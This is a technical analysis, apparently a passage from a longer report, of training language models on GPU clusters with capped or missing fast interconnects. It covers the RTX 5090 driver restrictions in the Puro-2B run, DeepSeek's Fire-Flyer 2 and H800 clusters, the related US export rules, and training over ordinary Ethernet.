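| Two cards, both directions added together | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s | 3.5× |
| Delay per transfer | 14.3 μs | 0.4 μs | 36× |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s | 2.8× |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one machine | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s | 1.9× |
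| All-reduce, 24 cards in three machines | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s | 2.2× |

The second row shows why all-reduce is so slow under the cap. With host staging, two cards sending to each other at the same time get no more total bandwidth than one card sending alone, so each direction gets 16 GB/s. In a ring all-reduce, every card sends and receives at once, and the four-card result is also about 16 GB/s.

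Main memory or the processor, rather than the bus, may be limiting two-way staging. In the Nvidia forum thread *Low P2P GPU bandwidth performance between GeForce GPUs*, an owner of four RTX 4090s reported a combined two-way bandwidth of about 31 GB/s for most pairs of cards, with P2P disabled. The RTX 4090 uses the previous PCIe generation, which is half as fast, so the newer bus seems to have brought almost no improvement, although the two results come from different machines.

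P2P helps most among cards connected to the same processor. With all eight cards in use, some traffic must cross between processors, and the gain falls from 2.8 times to 1.9 times. Luo and colleagues warn that the gain can disappear on some processors, often cheaper ones, that handle heavy traffic between cards badly.

The shorter delay is the largest improvement in the table, but it made little difference to this run. Puro-2B's cards passed activations to each other in 34 MB blocks. Sending a block takes about a millisecond even with host staging, so a 14-microsecond delay adds only about 1%.

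The three-machine result matters most for training across machines. Without GPUDirect RDMA, the all-reduce ran at 8.87 GB/s, or 71 Gb/s, on a network that can carry 400 Gb/s. Even a 100 Gb/s connection could have carried that traffic. The bottleneck was the detour through main memory, so a restriction inside the machine slowed traffic between machines by more than half.

On these servers, the restrictions also limited how much of the network the GPUs could use, which undermines the argument that the cap is irrelevant because the network is always slower than the links inside the machine. This matters only on fast networks. Enabling P2P alone was not enough to remove the limit, because Nvidia restricts GPUDirect RDMA separately. Luo and colleagues don't give the P2P setting for the slower of the two three-machine tests, so a machine with both restrictions might get slightly less than 8.87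 GB/s.

Even 19.93 GB/s is only 40% of the network's capacity, and the team expects a larger gain from a more balanced layout, with one network card for each processor. The forum post *PCIe5 P2P GPU via NICs faster than PCIe switch?* also suggests there is room for improvement. A user with professional RTX PRO 6000 cards got about 45 GB/s between GPUs through their network cards, compared with 40 GB/s directly through a shared PCIe switch. Communication between machines therefore doesn't have to be slower than communication within one if the network cards can access GPU memory.

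### Why the team avoided tensor parallelism

Luo and colleagues combined data and pipeline parallelism and left out tensor parallelism because of its heavy traffic. For the first phase, they split the model into two pipeline stages and ran 12 replicas. For the second, they used four stages and 24 replicas.

The team processed two sequences per microbatch. By the formulas in the previous section, splitting every layer across two cards (tensor parallelism) would have required each card to send 134 MB per layer, or 3.8 GB for all 28 layers. A card in a two-stage pipeline sends 34 MB per microbatch, less than a hundredth as much. With tensor parallelism, each layer would have needed about 6 milliseconds of arithmetic on two cards, plus 8.4 milliseconds of communication with host staging or 2.4 with P2P. Tensor parallelism would have been a poor choice even without the driver's restrictions. Narayanan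 and colleagues didn't use it for a model of this size on machines with NVLink either.

The team also put all the stages of each pipeline on nearby cards in the same machine, instead of further apart as their training software does by default, and used the network for the gradients. They said they did this to make training less sensitive to delays, but it also reduces network traffic. With 96 cards, each machine sends about 7.8 GB of gradients and updated weights per update (at two bytes per value). If each pipeline had run across four machines, the busiest machines would have sent around 19 GB, most of it activations. So for a small model with a large batch, it is better to keep pipeline traffic on the PCIe links, even if they are slow.

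Puro-2B's large vocabulary made the pipeline harder to balance. The output layer scores all 151,936 possible tokens, which takes as much computing as several ordinary layers. The team therefore put fewer ordinary layers on the card with the output layer, dividing the 28 layers into 18 and 10 in the first phase and into 9, 9, 9 and 1 in the second. An exhaustive search of the candidate configurations led to the same choice.

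### From 24 to 96 cards

In the first phase, each GPU sustained a median of 238 teraFLOP/s, which the team calculates as about 73% MFU against its weighted peak. In the second phase, which used four times as many cards, the median fell to 192 teraFLOP/s, or about 59% MFU. Total throughput was therefore 3.2 times as high as in the first phase.

The batch stayed at 1,536 sequences on both 24 and 96 cards, so each card had a quarter as much work per update on 96. The published GPU-hours and token counts imply that an update took 12.9 seconds on 24 cards and 4.06 seconds on 96. Perfect scaling would have given 3.23 seconds on 96 cards, 0.83 seconds less.

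The longer pipeline accounts for about 0.24 seconds of this. In the first phase, 64 microbatches passed through two stages, and the pipeline bubble took up 1.5% of the time. In the second, 32 microbatches passed through four stages, and the bubble took up 8.6%.

Exchanging gradients probably accounts for another 0.3 to 0.45 seconds. The exchange takes about as long on 96 cards as on 24, while computing takes a quarter as long. Luo and colleagues also say that the exchange takes up a growing share of each update. The remaining time may have gone into work that doesn't shrink with more cards, such as parts of the weight update.

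NVLink would not have prevented much of this loss. The pipeline bubble depends on the number of stages, and the gradients have to cross the network regardless of how the cards inside each machine are linked. More memory per card might have helped more by allowing fewer pipeline stages.

### Larger models and slower networks

The Puro-2B team says they chose the model's small size partly because of the RTX 5090's memory and communication limits. They trained it on about 700 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that would make the best use of the computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would train a model with about 12 billion parameters, which would have six times as many gradients to exchange per update and would need more cards to hold each replica.

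Luo and colleagues accept that a larger model or cluster would require redesigning communication and memory, and they expect the card's 32 GB of memory to become a bottleneck. Their run used about 1.7×10²² operations, one thirty-fifth of what the 70B example needs. The run shows that capped hardware can train a small model efficiently, but it doesn't test cases where tensor parallelism becomes valuable.

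The result doesn't apply to ordinary office or home networks either. On 10 Gb/s Ethernet, exchanging the gradients would take about 6 seconds per update in the second phase, longer than the whole update took on InfiniBand.

### An estimate for Nvidia's standard driver

Luo and colleagues note that their method also works with the standard driver, but with lower bandwidth between machines. They don't report a full run with that driver, so the effect of the restrictions has to be estimated from their published figures.

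The table assumes that gradients and updated weights take two bytes per value and that the network path runs at the speeds from the three-machine all-reduce test. The exchange times and slowdowns are estimates calculated from measured inputs.

| | 24 cards | 96 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update in the actual run | 12.9 s | 4.06 s |
| Gradient exchange with GPUDirect RDMA | 0.37 s | 0.39 s |
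| Gradient exchange without it | 0.84 s | 0.88 s |
| Estimated slowdown | 4% | 12% |

Little of the extra time can overlap with computing, because the gradients are complete only when the last microbatch finishes, and a microbatch takes about 0.1 seconds on 96 cards.

The slowdown could well be larger. Many training programs store each gradient value in four bytes, which would raise the estimates to 5% and 18%. Without P2P, passing activations between pipeline stages would also add as much as 0.1 seconds to each update.

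The assumed speed with GPUDirect RDMA may be too low as well. In the all-reduce test, all 24 cards exchanged the same data, which put more load on the links inside the machines than the training run did. The two-level formula suggests that the network itself ran at about 41 GB/s in that test. If training reached that speed, losing GPUDirect RDMA would cause a larger slowdown, about 6% on 24 cards and 27% on 96, including the effects of four-byte gradients and slower pipeline transfers.

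Over both phases, the run would have needed an estimated 10% to 22% more GPU-hours. It would have taken 1.2 to 2.6 days longer than the actual 17.6 days and cost $7,600 to $8,400 in total. The lower half of each range seems more likely, because its assumptions explain more of the efficiency the team lost in going from 24 to 96 cards. However, no one has measured the all-reduce speed across all twelve machines in either state, and a result different from the one assumed would change the estimate.

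At this price, the RTX 5090 would still offer more than twice as much peak arithmetic per dollar as the H200, based on the team's rates. Most of the estimated slowdown comes from losing GPUDirect RDMA. The slower pipeline transfers, the part that clearly depends on P2P, would add less than 1% on 24 cards and at most 2.5% on 96.

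## DeepSeek's two clusters with missing or reduced NVLink

Puro-2B ran on at most twelve machines, too few to show how slow links inside a machine affect a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has described two clusters of that size. Fire-Flyer 2 has about 10,000 A100 GPUs and originally had no NVLink. The other has 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower NVLink to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek used the H800s to train V3, a language model released in December 2024.

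Only some of DeepSeek's experience applies to consumer cards. Other developers could copy its software and its ways of dividing the work, but its data-centre GPUs had advantages that consumer cards lack. An A100 in its cluster had 40 GB of memory and an H800 had 80 GB, compared with 32 GB on an RTX 5090. Nvidia's driver also allows P2P and GPUDirect RDMA on both data-centre models. Both clusters had fast InfiniBand, with one 200 Gb/s network card per machine in Fire-Flyer 2 and one 400 Gb/s card per GPU in the H800 cluster.

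Fire-Flyer 2 is a closer match to a capped cluster than DeepSeek's H800 cluster, because the H800's reduced NVLink still delivered about 160 GB/s in each direction. That is 11 times what Luo and colleagues measured for eight RTX 5090s with host staging.

### Summing gradients in main memory

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster that DeepSeek built in 2021, mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as the image classifier ResNet. Each machine has eight A100s on ordinary PCIe cards, attached directly to its two CPUs. Nvidia's own DGX-A100 connects all eight GPUs with NVLink at 600 GB/s (counting both directions) and has nine network cards.

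NCCL performed poorly on DeepSeek's machines. In all-reduce tests with 186 MiB of data on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, it reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. DeepSeek therefore wrote its own library, HFReduce, which does the adding on the machine's processors:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients to main memory in small chunks.
2. Once a chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the processors add the eight copies together.
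3. The machines combine their sums over the network. They form a tree in which each machine adds the sums from the machines below it to its own and passes the result up, and the grand total then travels back down. (HFReduce uses two such trees at once to spread the load.)
4. Each machine copies the total back to its GPUs.

Different chunks go through different steps at the same time, so the network doesn't have to wait for the processors to finish adding.

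The data cross each GPU's PCIe connection once in each direction, whereas in NCCL's ring they cross it almost twice. The copying also runs on a separate unit of the GPU, as in the program by Schultheis and Alistarh, so it doesn't take computing power from training.

In the same test, HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s. Some of its advantage over NCCL came from the machines' AMD processors. An and colleagues learned from AMD and Nvidia engineers that these processors lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. Those transfers peaked at about 9 GiB/s on a network that can carry 25 GB/s, so NCCL would probably do better with other processors. Driver support for direct transfers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will be fast.

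Main memory is also a bottleneck for HFReduce. Copying and adding the gradients requires memory reads and writes totaling 24 times the size of the gradients on one GPU. At a practical memory speed of 320 GB/s, that limits the all-reduce to about 13 GB/s. The measured speed was lower because two of the eight GPUs share a connection to the processor.

### Whether HFReduce would work on capped cards

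HFReduce never sends data directly from one GPU to another, so the intra-machine cap barely affects it. Its speeds are the data size divided by the time taken. As bus bandwidth, they are nearly twice as high, about 12 to 16 GB/s.

Luo and colleagues measured only 8.87 GB/s across three machines without GPUDirect RDMA, even though their PCIe connections and network were twice as fast as Fire-Flyer 2's. They may therefore have lost much of the speed because of how NCCL routes data through main memory, and better software might recover it. If so, the estimate that Puro-2B would have needed 10% to 22% more GPU-hours with Nvidia's standard driver is too high for a team willing to write its own communication library.

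HFReduce would need changes for consumer cards because it uses GDRCopy, which depends on GPUDirect RDMA, to reduce memory traffic in the last step. Without GDRCopy, memory traffic rises from 24 times the size of the gradients to 30 times. To make full use of a 400 Gb/s network, main memory would then have to move about 750 GB/s, more than twice the bandwidth of Fire-Flyer 2's memory. A 100 Gb/s network would need about 190 GB/s, well within that bandwidth.

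### How well Fire-Flyer 2 scaled

DeepSeek's training software starts sending some gradients while the GPUs are still computing others. Using HFReduce, it trained the image classifier VGG16 in half the time that PyTorch's standard method took with NCCL. The software kept nearly 88% of the ideal speed when going from 32 to 512 GPUs.

The tests with language models are more relevant here. Both used pipeline parallelism and a fixed batch size as the number of GPUs grew.

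| Model | GPUs | Time per update | Share of ideal speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 64 | 64.1 s | baseline |
| LLaMA-13B | 512 | 9.7 s | 82% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 | 79.6 s | baseline |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 320 | 10.7 s | 93% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 | 6.5 s | 76% |

An and colleagues report a scaling efficiency of 91% for LLaMA-13B, but their reported times give 82%. Those times imply about 159 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 64 GPUs and 131 on 512, or 51% and 42% of the A100's peak. If each microbatch held one sequence and the pipeline used the standard schedule, the growing pipeline bubble would explain a little under half of the efficiency loss at the largest GPU count for each model. NVLink wouldn't have prevented that part of the loss unless it had allowed a shorter pipeline.

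Unlike the Puro-2B team, DeepSeek spread each pipeline across several machines, so the eight GPUs in a machine belonged to eight different replicas. It said it did this to stagger the pipeline traffic, because all eight GPUs share one network card.

This arrangement can also reduce total traffic. When the eight GPUs hold the same layers, the machine can sum their gradients and send only one set. For LLaMA-13B on 512 GPUs, the busiest machines would send about 23 GB per update, compared with 51 GB if each pipeline stayed inside one machine (at two bytes per value). Puro-2B had few gradients compared with its activations, so keeping its pipelines inside machines was better. The best layout for slow internal links depends on the size of the model and the batch.

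### What Fire-Flyer 2 saved

An and colleagues compared their cluster with one of similar size built to Nvidia's design. The prices are in relative units.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, per GPU | 220 teraFLOP/s | 263 teraFLOP/s |
| Power per machine | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
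| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

DeepSeek concluded that its A100 cluster delivered about 80% of the performance of a comparable cluster with NVLink for half the price. That 80% figure comes from matrix multiplication, so it doesn't include time lost to communication. The performance gap reflects the slower PCIe version of the A100 and would exist even with perfect links. Nearly a third of the saving came from the much smaller network, so leaving out NVLink doesn't account for all of it.

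### Why DeepSeek added NVLink after all

DeepSeek originally left out NVLink to save money and keep the machines stable, since HFReduce was fast enough for the models of the time. But it left room for NVLink bridges, connectors that join two cards, and installed them when it turned to large language models. The bridges provide 600 GB/s within each pair of GPUs, which makes two-way tensor parallelism more efficient. They also raised HFReduce's all-reduce speed to more than 10 GB/s, because each pair now adds its gradients over NVLink before sending anything to main memory.

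The bridges also brought new faults. NVLink errors made up 43% of the GPU errors logged on the cluster over a year. An and colleagues advise deciding whether to install NVLink based on actual needs.

Fire-Flyer 2 gives some support to both conjectures about the cap. DeepSeek trained small models on hundreds of GPUs without NVLink and lost little speed. For large language models, its engineers decided that NVLink between pairs of GPUs was worth the cost and the extra faults, even though they had years of experience with a working alternative. RTX 5090s don't support NVLink, so their owners can't add it.

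### The export rule behind the H800

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's overview of the rule, lists the link criterion as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding memory. The rule covered only chips that also exceeded a threshold for arithmetic speed, so Nvidia could still sell China a very fast chip if its links stayed below 600 GB/s.

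The H800 was such a chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, compared with the H100's 900 GB/s. The paper also mentions a cut in 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models. Adding about 128 GB/s for PCIe brings the H800's total to about 528 GB/s, which is under the limit. An RTX 5090 has only PCIe, so the criterion would have exempted it however fast its arithmetic was.

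The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for these controls, dropped the criterion in October 2023. It based the decision on public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that made the change, the agency also says it rewrote the definition of a restricted chip to simplify the calculations.

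Outside accounts emphasize evasion more. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the agency removed the interconnect bandwidth criterion and added "performance density", which relates a chip's arithmetic speed to its area, to counter workarounds. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that officials expected the new threshold to cover the H800 and the A800, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the first rule.

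The agency made this change more than a year before V3 came out, so V3 can't have been the reason for it. V3 is better seen as a later test of the agency's decision to stop relying on link speeds.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 61 layers each contain 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token, and the model also routes each token to eight of the other 256. As a result, only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

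In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) describes dividing the model into 16 pipeline stages and distributing each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. This "expert parallelism" creates a new kind of traffic, because each token's activations have to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Without countermeasures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

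DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism in training. Zhao and colleagues explain that it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink. The technical report gives a slightly different explanation, that careful use of memory let the team train without "costly" tensor parallelism. For example, the team recomputed the results of some operations that needed little compute instead of storing them, and kept many activations in an 8-bit format.

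A rough calculation suggests that the NVLink cut was only part of the reason. Suppose eight GPUs had shared each layer, each computing at 400 teraFLOP/s and getting 80% of NVLink's nominal speed. If V3's layers behaved like ordinary layers with the same number of active parameters, the GPUs would have been busy about 64% of the time on H800s and 80% on H100s. Even on H100s, losing a fifth of the time would have been unattractive when the model could be divided in other ways.

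DeepSeek also designed the model to limit network traffic. A token whose eight experts were in eight different machines would cross the network eight times, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts in at most four machines. The sending GPU transmits the token once to each of those machines, and NVLink passes it on to the GPUs that hold the experts. This halves the worst-case network traffic, but the hardware then affects which experts the model can choose.

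To hide the remaining traffic, DeepSeek developed a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that the GPU can compute for one while the other waits for data. DualPipe also splits the backward pass in two, as Qi and colleagues do, and feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. With p stages, the total bubble time is

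(p/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

where B is the time for a full backward pass, W the part of it that calculates weight gradients, and FB the time for an overlapping forward and backward pass. The standard schedule's bubble is (p − 1) × (F + B), with F the time for a forward pass. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the bubble took up 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds per update. The two-ended design requires two copies of the model's parameters, but according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work showed that this part was unnecessary.

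Even with this schedule, communication took computing power. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the GPU's arithmetic, to move data. The run reached 39% or 44% MFU, depending on how one counts the attention layers. Both figures are measured against the 16-bit peak, although V3 did most of its matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format that is up to twice as fast. The GPUs therefore fell well short of their potential, but slow links are only one possible cause, since Zhao and colleagues also describe large overheads from converting between number formats.

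The whole training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per hour, excluding earlier research and experiments.

V3's design wouldn't transfer well to machines like the Puro-2B team's. With one 400 Gb/s network card for eight GPUs, each GPU has an eighth of the H800's network bandwidth but more than a third of its arithmetic speed. Expert traffic would take about three times as long as computing, so no schedule could hide all of it behind computation. Passing tokens between GPUs inside the machine would need up to 12.5 GB/s per GPU, which is roughly what host staging provides, so the network would be a bigger problem than the cap on links inside the machine.

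### What the NVLink cut cost DeepSeek

V3 can be read as proof that the 2022 limit failed. DeepSeek trained it on chips whose NVLink Nvidia had slowed down to comply with that limit, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model beat other open models and performed comparably to leading closed ones. V3 can also be read as evidence that the limit made training harder without preventing it. DeepSeek had to write custom communication code, restrict the model's routing and give up tensor parallelism in training, which a less capable team might not have managed.

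The second reading attributes too much to NVLink. DeepSeek's routing limit and DualPipe mainly deal with slow traffic between machines, and the export rule didn't slow the network. Zhao and colleagues say the eight network cards per machine compensate for the weaker NVLink, but that is one card per GPU, which An and colleagues describe as comparable to Nvidia's H100 machines. A team with H100s would have faced the same network bottleneck and had good reason to use the same techniques.

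V3 also didn't use all the NVLink bandwidth available for expert traffic. DeepSeek calculated that each token could use an average of 3.2 experts per machine, or 13 in total, without increasing communication overhead, but V3 uses only eight. Faster NVLink would have done little to speed up this traffic, so the clearest effect of the bandwidth cut was to make tensor parallelism less attractive.

That would have mattered more in a larger cluster. V3's batch grew to 15,360 sequences, or 7.5 for each of the 2,048 GPUs. A plain pipeline needs only four per GPU to stay 80% busy. DeepSeek's network design could theoretically connect 16,384 GPUs. At that size, the same batch would be less than one sequence per GPU, so several GPUs would have to share the work on each sequence.

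Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept DeepSeek's cluster to just over two thousand GPUs. The limited supply of chips therefore constrained DeepSeek before the slower links could slow training much. The 2022 criterion does not seem to have prevented training at this scale, though it did hinder DeepSeek, probably modestly. Measuring how much would require repeating the run on H100s. The result is also weak evidence about GPUs with no NVLink at all, or about clusters with slow networks.

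### Since V3

Link speed matters more for running models now than it did when DeepSeek designed V3. Zhao and colleagues estimate that expert traffic over a 400 Gb/s network limits V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. On Nvidia's system of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, the limit would be about 1,200. Both numbers are theoretical, and they compare a network with a much larger NVLink group, so they don't measure the difference between an H800 and an H100. Slow generation also slows training, because training now includes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones.

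DeepSeek continued to serve V3 and its successor R1 on H800s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 32 GPUs for reading prompts and groups of 144 for writing answers, and presents DeepSeek's methods as a guide to running the same models on Huawei's hardware.

US policy has moved from limiting links to limiting arithmetic performance and the number of chips shipped. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia offered China the H20, which has much weaker arithmetic than the H100 but full-speed NVLink. According to *The H20 Problem*, a report by the think tank IFP, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) found that designs complying with the newer limits could still generate text up to 27% faster than a restricted chip. US licence conditions published in the Federal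 Register in January 2026 cap a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers in the United States.

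## Clusters on ordinary Ethernet

The Puro-2B team and DeepSeek both connected their machines with InfiniBand at 200 Gb/s or more. A small laboratory is more likely to have Ethernet at 1 or 10 Gb/s, which may be so slow that the speed of the links inside each machine doesn't matter.

### NVLink inside, Ethernet outside

*InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning*, an undated post on a personal blog, tests machines with the reverse of the consumer-card problem: their internal GPU links are fast, and Ethernet between them is the slower part. The author used up to eight Azure machines, each with eight H100s and full-speed NVLink. The author connected them first by InfiniBand, with eight 400 Gb/s cards per machine, and then by a single Ethernet card per machine using TCP, the protocol of ordinary networks. A common setting for turning InfiniBand off had no effect on these machines,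 so the author ran a bandwidth test to confirm that the traffic had moved to Ethernet.

| Model | Machines | Tokens/s, InfiniBand | Tokens/s, Ethernet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 65,274 | 65,230 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 131,018 | 4,968 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 502,991 | 18,710 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 9,127 | 203 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | 30,175 | 784 | 38.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 83,583 | 1,501 | 55.7 |

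Across all the multi-machine tests, training over InfiniBand was 26 to 28 times as fast as over Ethernet for the 7B model and 38 to 45 times as fast for the 72B model. On Ethernet, eight machines trained the 7B model at 29% of the speed of one machine alone. NVLink couldn't help, because the GPUs spent nearly all their time waiting for data from other machines.

Much of the gap is due to the set-up. The Ethernet card has a nominal speed of 80 Gb/s, but TCP delivered only 3.19 GB/s, or about 25 Gb/s. The author attributes this shortfall to the load TCP puts on the processor. InfiniBand delivered 392 GB/s, 122 times as much as TCP.

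The author also used sharded data parallelism across all the machines. With two gatherings of the weights and one distribution of gradients per step, about three times the model's 14 GB crossed each machine's connection. At 3.19 GB/s that takes 13 seconds, which agrees well with the 13.5 seconds that Ethernet added to a half-second step. (The author's own estimate is 6.5 seconds, but it assumes that only half of each layer crosses the network, whereas in a ring nearly all of it crosses every link.)

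This traffic doesn't depend on how many tokens a GPU processes per step, which was only 4,096 here. The 72B and Mixtral tests used 2,048, which by itself would roughly double the ratio. The author attributes the 72B model's larger gap to its larger layers, but larger layers also take longer to compute, so the smaller batch is a better explanation. Mixtral has a further handicap because it is a mixture-of-experts model, and the GPUs fetch all eight experts in each layer although each token uses only two.

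Training would suit Ethernet better if each machine kept a full copy of the 7B model, divided among its eight GPUs. Only gradients would cross the network, once per update, taking about 7.7 seconds. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, the arithmetic would take 8 seconds, so InfiniBand would be about twice as fast as Ethernet instead of 27 times as fast. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches, though, and Ethernet would still slow it badly.

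That plan relies on NVLink, because the GPUs in each machine have to keep gathering weights from each other. At the bus bandwidth Luo and colleagues measured, eight capped RTX 5090s would need about 2.5 seconds of this traffic for every 1.1 seconds of arithmetic, so their internal links would slow training more than the 25 Gb/s network does. Dividing the model into an eight-stage pipeline instead would need hardly any internal bandwidth and leave the cards idle about 5% of the time. So even here, the cap mainly determines how to divide the model.

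Ethernet can also be much faster than it was in this test. In *Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training*, Hanindhito, Patel and John (2024) connected two machines by Ethernet with RDMA, using two 200 Gb/s cards in each. Each machine had four A100s with NVLink. Adding the second machine raised the total speed of plain data parallelism from 438 to 640 teraFLOP/s. When Nvidia's Megatron-LM software split the model itself across all the GPUs, adding the second machine cut speed from 331 to 121 teraFLOP/s, although it also allowed a model twice as large. A single machine that kept part of the training state in main memory trained that larger model at 191 teraFLOP/s, faster than the two machines together.

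Hanindhito and colleagues also found that their network cards reached 93% of their theoretical speed when reading main memory, but only 52% when reading GPU memory directly. They suspect congestion inside the AMD processors. DeepSeek's engineers also found these processors poor at direct transfers. On such processors, consumer cards may therefore lose less by lacking GPUDirect RDMA.

### Pipelines over 1 Gb/s

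Pipeline parallelism should work best on a slow network. The documentation for Forgather, a training program that supports home clusters, describes a run with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three GPUs, one in one machine and two in another, connected by 1 Gb/s Ethernet. The GPUs were presumably RTX 3090s, because the documentation names that card for a smaller test with the same layout. All three stayed busy, at about 40% MFU, and the run used about 28% of the network's capacity.

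The documentation gives neither the throughput nor a single-machine baseline, but throughput can be estimated from the network use. The model's layers are 4,096 units wide, so about 8 KB crosses the network in each direction for every token. That implies between 2,100 and 4,300 tokens per second, depending on whether the 28% network use counts both directions together. The two GPUs in the same machine exchanged at most 35 MB/s each way, far less than host staging can carry, so the cap could hardly have slowed them.

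Faster cards would use more of the same connection, about 70% for three RTX 5090s at the 150 teraFLOP/s assumed earlier. The run also had only one replica, so it had no gradients to average between machines. At 1 Gb/s, averaging gradients with a second replica on another pair of machines would add more than a minute to every update. The test shows that machines on a slow network can together hold a 7B model during training, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can speed up training by adding many more machines.

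In *You have got a few GPUs, now what?!*, Aceto, Guida and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of parallelism on the same slow network, using two machines with two A40s each. The A40 is a data-centre card, so Nvidia's restriction on GeForce cards doesn't apply, but these machines had no NVLink. The table gives the approximate throughput for the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters).

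| Parallelism | Two GPUs in one machine | Across two machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 55,000 tokens/s | 6,000–10,000 tokens/s |
| Pipeline | 22,000 tokens/s | 7,000–9,000 tokens/s |
| Tensor | 26,000 tokens/s | 1,460 tokens/s |

Even inside one machine, tensor parallelism was slower on two GPUs than on one because PCIe is slow and the model's layers are narrow. Across the network, it sent 1,170 GB per run, compared with 174 GB for pipeline parallelism. For this model, every method was slower across two machines than on a single GPU.

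The result for data parallelism is partly due to small batches of at most 16 sequences. The GPUs computed for less than a second between exchanges that take at least two seconds at 1 Gb/s. Larger batches would have narrowed the gap, as they did in the H100 test. The pipeline's main advantage was memory, which let Aceto and colleagues train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

Rao (2026), in *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, got a more favourable result by combining methods. Rao used TCP to connect two virtual machines on FABRIC, an American academic research network. One had two Quadro RTX 6000 workstation cards and the other had two slower T4s. Training a slightly shortened version of GPT-2 large with a pipeline between the machines, and the work split inside each one, reached 8.71 teraFLOP/s, compared with 4.82 for data parallelism.

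The combined method also did best when the machines were far apart, with delays of tens of milliseconds, but it was slower than data parallelism when the model fitted on the GPUs of one machine. So whether a pipeline is worthwhile depends on both the model's size and the network.

### Data parallelism with fewer bytes

For models that fit on one card, data parallelism can work well over 10 Gb/s. *Data Parallelism using standard Ethernet*, another undated personal write-up, describes training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters, on four machines with one RTX 3090 each. Training took 25 hours on one card and 9.1 hours on four. The four cards reached only 68.8% of the ideal speed because each 234-millisecond step was followed by 106 milliseconds of gradient exchange.

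The team made three changes without buying any hardware:

- Sending gradients in two bytes instead of four raised the efficiency to 81.5%.
- Exchanging them after every second step instead of every step raised it to 89.8%.
- Using a second 10 Gb/s port on each network card raised it to 94.5%.

These percentages come from a formula that assumes each change reduces communication exactly in proportion, so real efficiency may have been slightly lower.

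ResNet-50 is an easy case because it has few parameters for the amount of arithmetic it does. A language model with 2 billion parameters has 80 times as many gradients to exchange. Four RTX 5090s would take 4.8 seconds to exchange them at 10 Gb/s. Keeping the exchange to a tenth of the time would require a batch of about 2.1 million tokens. That is a reasonable batch size for pretraining, but if it were split across many more machines, each card would have too little work between exchanges.

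Lim, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Model Training in Multi-cluster Environments with Consumer-grade GPUs*, went further and did not send most of the gradients. They designed their system, StellaTrain, for laboratories that pool machines over connections of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. The result is now dated, and the largest model had only 139 million parameters.

On consumer cards, gradients pass through main memory anyway, so StellaTrain has the CPU select the gradient blocks with the largest values and send only those. It then updates only the corresponding weights, which took 1.3 milliseconds instead of 172 in one test. For one image model, StellaTrain discarded 97% of the gradients at 1 Gb/s and 99.5% at 100 Mb/s. It also applies most layers' updates one step late, so the GPUs can keep computing during the transfer.

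In tests on eight gaming cards in four machines, StellaTrain reached the same training loss 14 to 36 times as fast as methods without compression at 1 Gb/s, and 128 to 257 times as fast at 100 Mb/s. These factors reflect how badly the methods without compression performed more than how much the extra machines helped.

A test with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 allows a fairer comparison. Two RTX 4090s in one machine ran 17.8 iterations per second. All eight cards ran 1.58 with PyTorch's standard data parallelism and 27.2 with StellaTrain. With StellaTrain, adding the other three machines, two of which had slower cards, increased throughput by 53%. The figures presumably add up the iterations of all the GPUs, because a full set of gradients couldn't cross a 1 Gb/s network 1.58 times per second.

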